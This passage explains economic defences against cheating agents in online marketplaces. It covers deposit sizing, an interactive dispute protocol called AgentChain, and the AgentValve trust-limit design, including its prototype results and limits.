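A deposit adds a penalty. Suppose an agent can gain *G* by cheating, and there is a probability *q* that someone proves it, in which case the agent gains nothing and loses its deposit *D*. Cheating loses money on average if

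*D* > *G*(1 − *q*) / *q*.

If the gain from cheating is $100, the deposit has to exceed $100 when the customer can prove half of all cheating, and $900 when the customer can prove only one case in ten. Honest agents must lock up the same amount, which is hard on small operators.

Deposits therefore work best where cheating is easy to prove. In another part of the *ERC-8004* discussion, a developer describes AgentChain, where a worker puts down a deposit, runs a computation and posts the result. Anyone can dispute the result during a waiting period. The two sides then repeatedly narrow down where their calculations diverge until they reach a single step that a program can check. This takes 11 rounds for a computation of 4 billion steps. The loser forfeits its deposit. This procedure can't settle disputes about matters of taste, such as whether a birthday poem is good.

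### Limiting what a good name can buy

A marketplace can also limit how much money a reputation puts at risk. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes replacing scores with dollar limits. Each agent sets a limit on how much it trusts another, and the maximum-flow rule lets a payment through only if the paths of trust from buyer to seller have enough unused capacity to cover it.

If honest agents extend two links of $10 each to a fraudster's network, they can have at most $20 at risk there at any time, however many fakes the network contains. When a buyer pays, the system reserves the necessary link capacity. If the buyer is happy, the system releases that capacity and raises the buyer's direct limit for that seller by the amount paid. If the buyer reports a problem, the system permanently removes the capacity.

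A new seller gets its first link from one of a few trusted accounts by paying a fee equal to the limit it receives. A fraudster who pays $10 to enter can steal only $10 through that link, so it gains nothing. The fee is a very direct form of Friedman and Resnick's cost for newcomers.

Dishonest buyers can also attack the system by paying honest sellers and then complaining, which uses up trust between honest agents. The design limits the damage by capping path length. If a path can have at most four links, a buyer who has paid honest agents $100 in total can destroy at most $300 of trust between them.

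Zhang, Luo and Kate tested a prototype with up to 10,000 fake identities, and the money at risk stayed within the limit. Approving a typical payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21, which is fine for a $50 purchase but too much for a request worth a tenth of a cent. The guarantee depends on the initial trusted accounts being honest.

It also lets a fraudster build trust first and cheat later. After ten honest $100 jobs for one buyer, a seller has a direct limit of $1,000 with that buyer and can cheat on one payment of that size. The buyer knows the possible loss in advance if only the payment is at risk. If the buyer also gave the agent access to private files or a company's code, the damage could far exceed any limit in the system.
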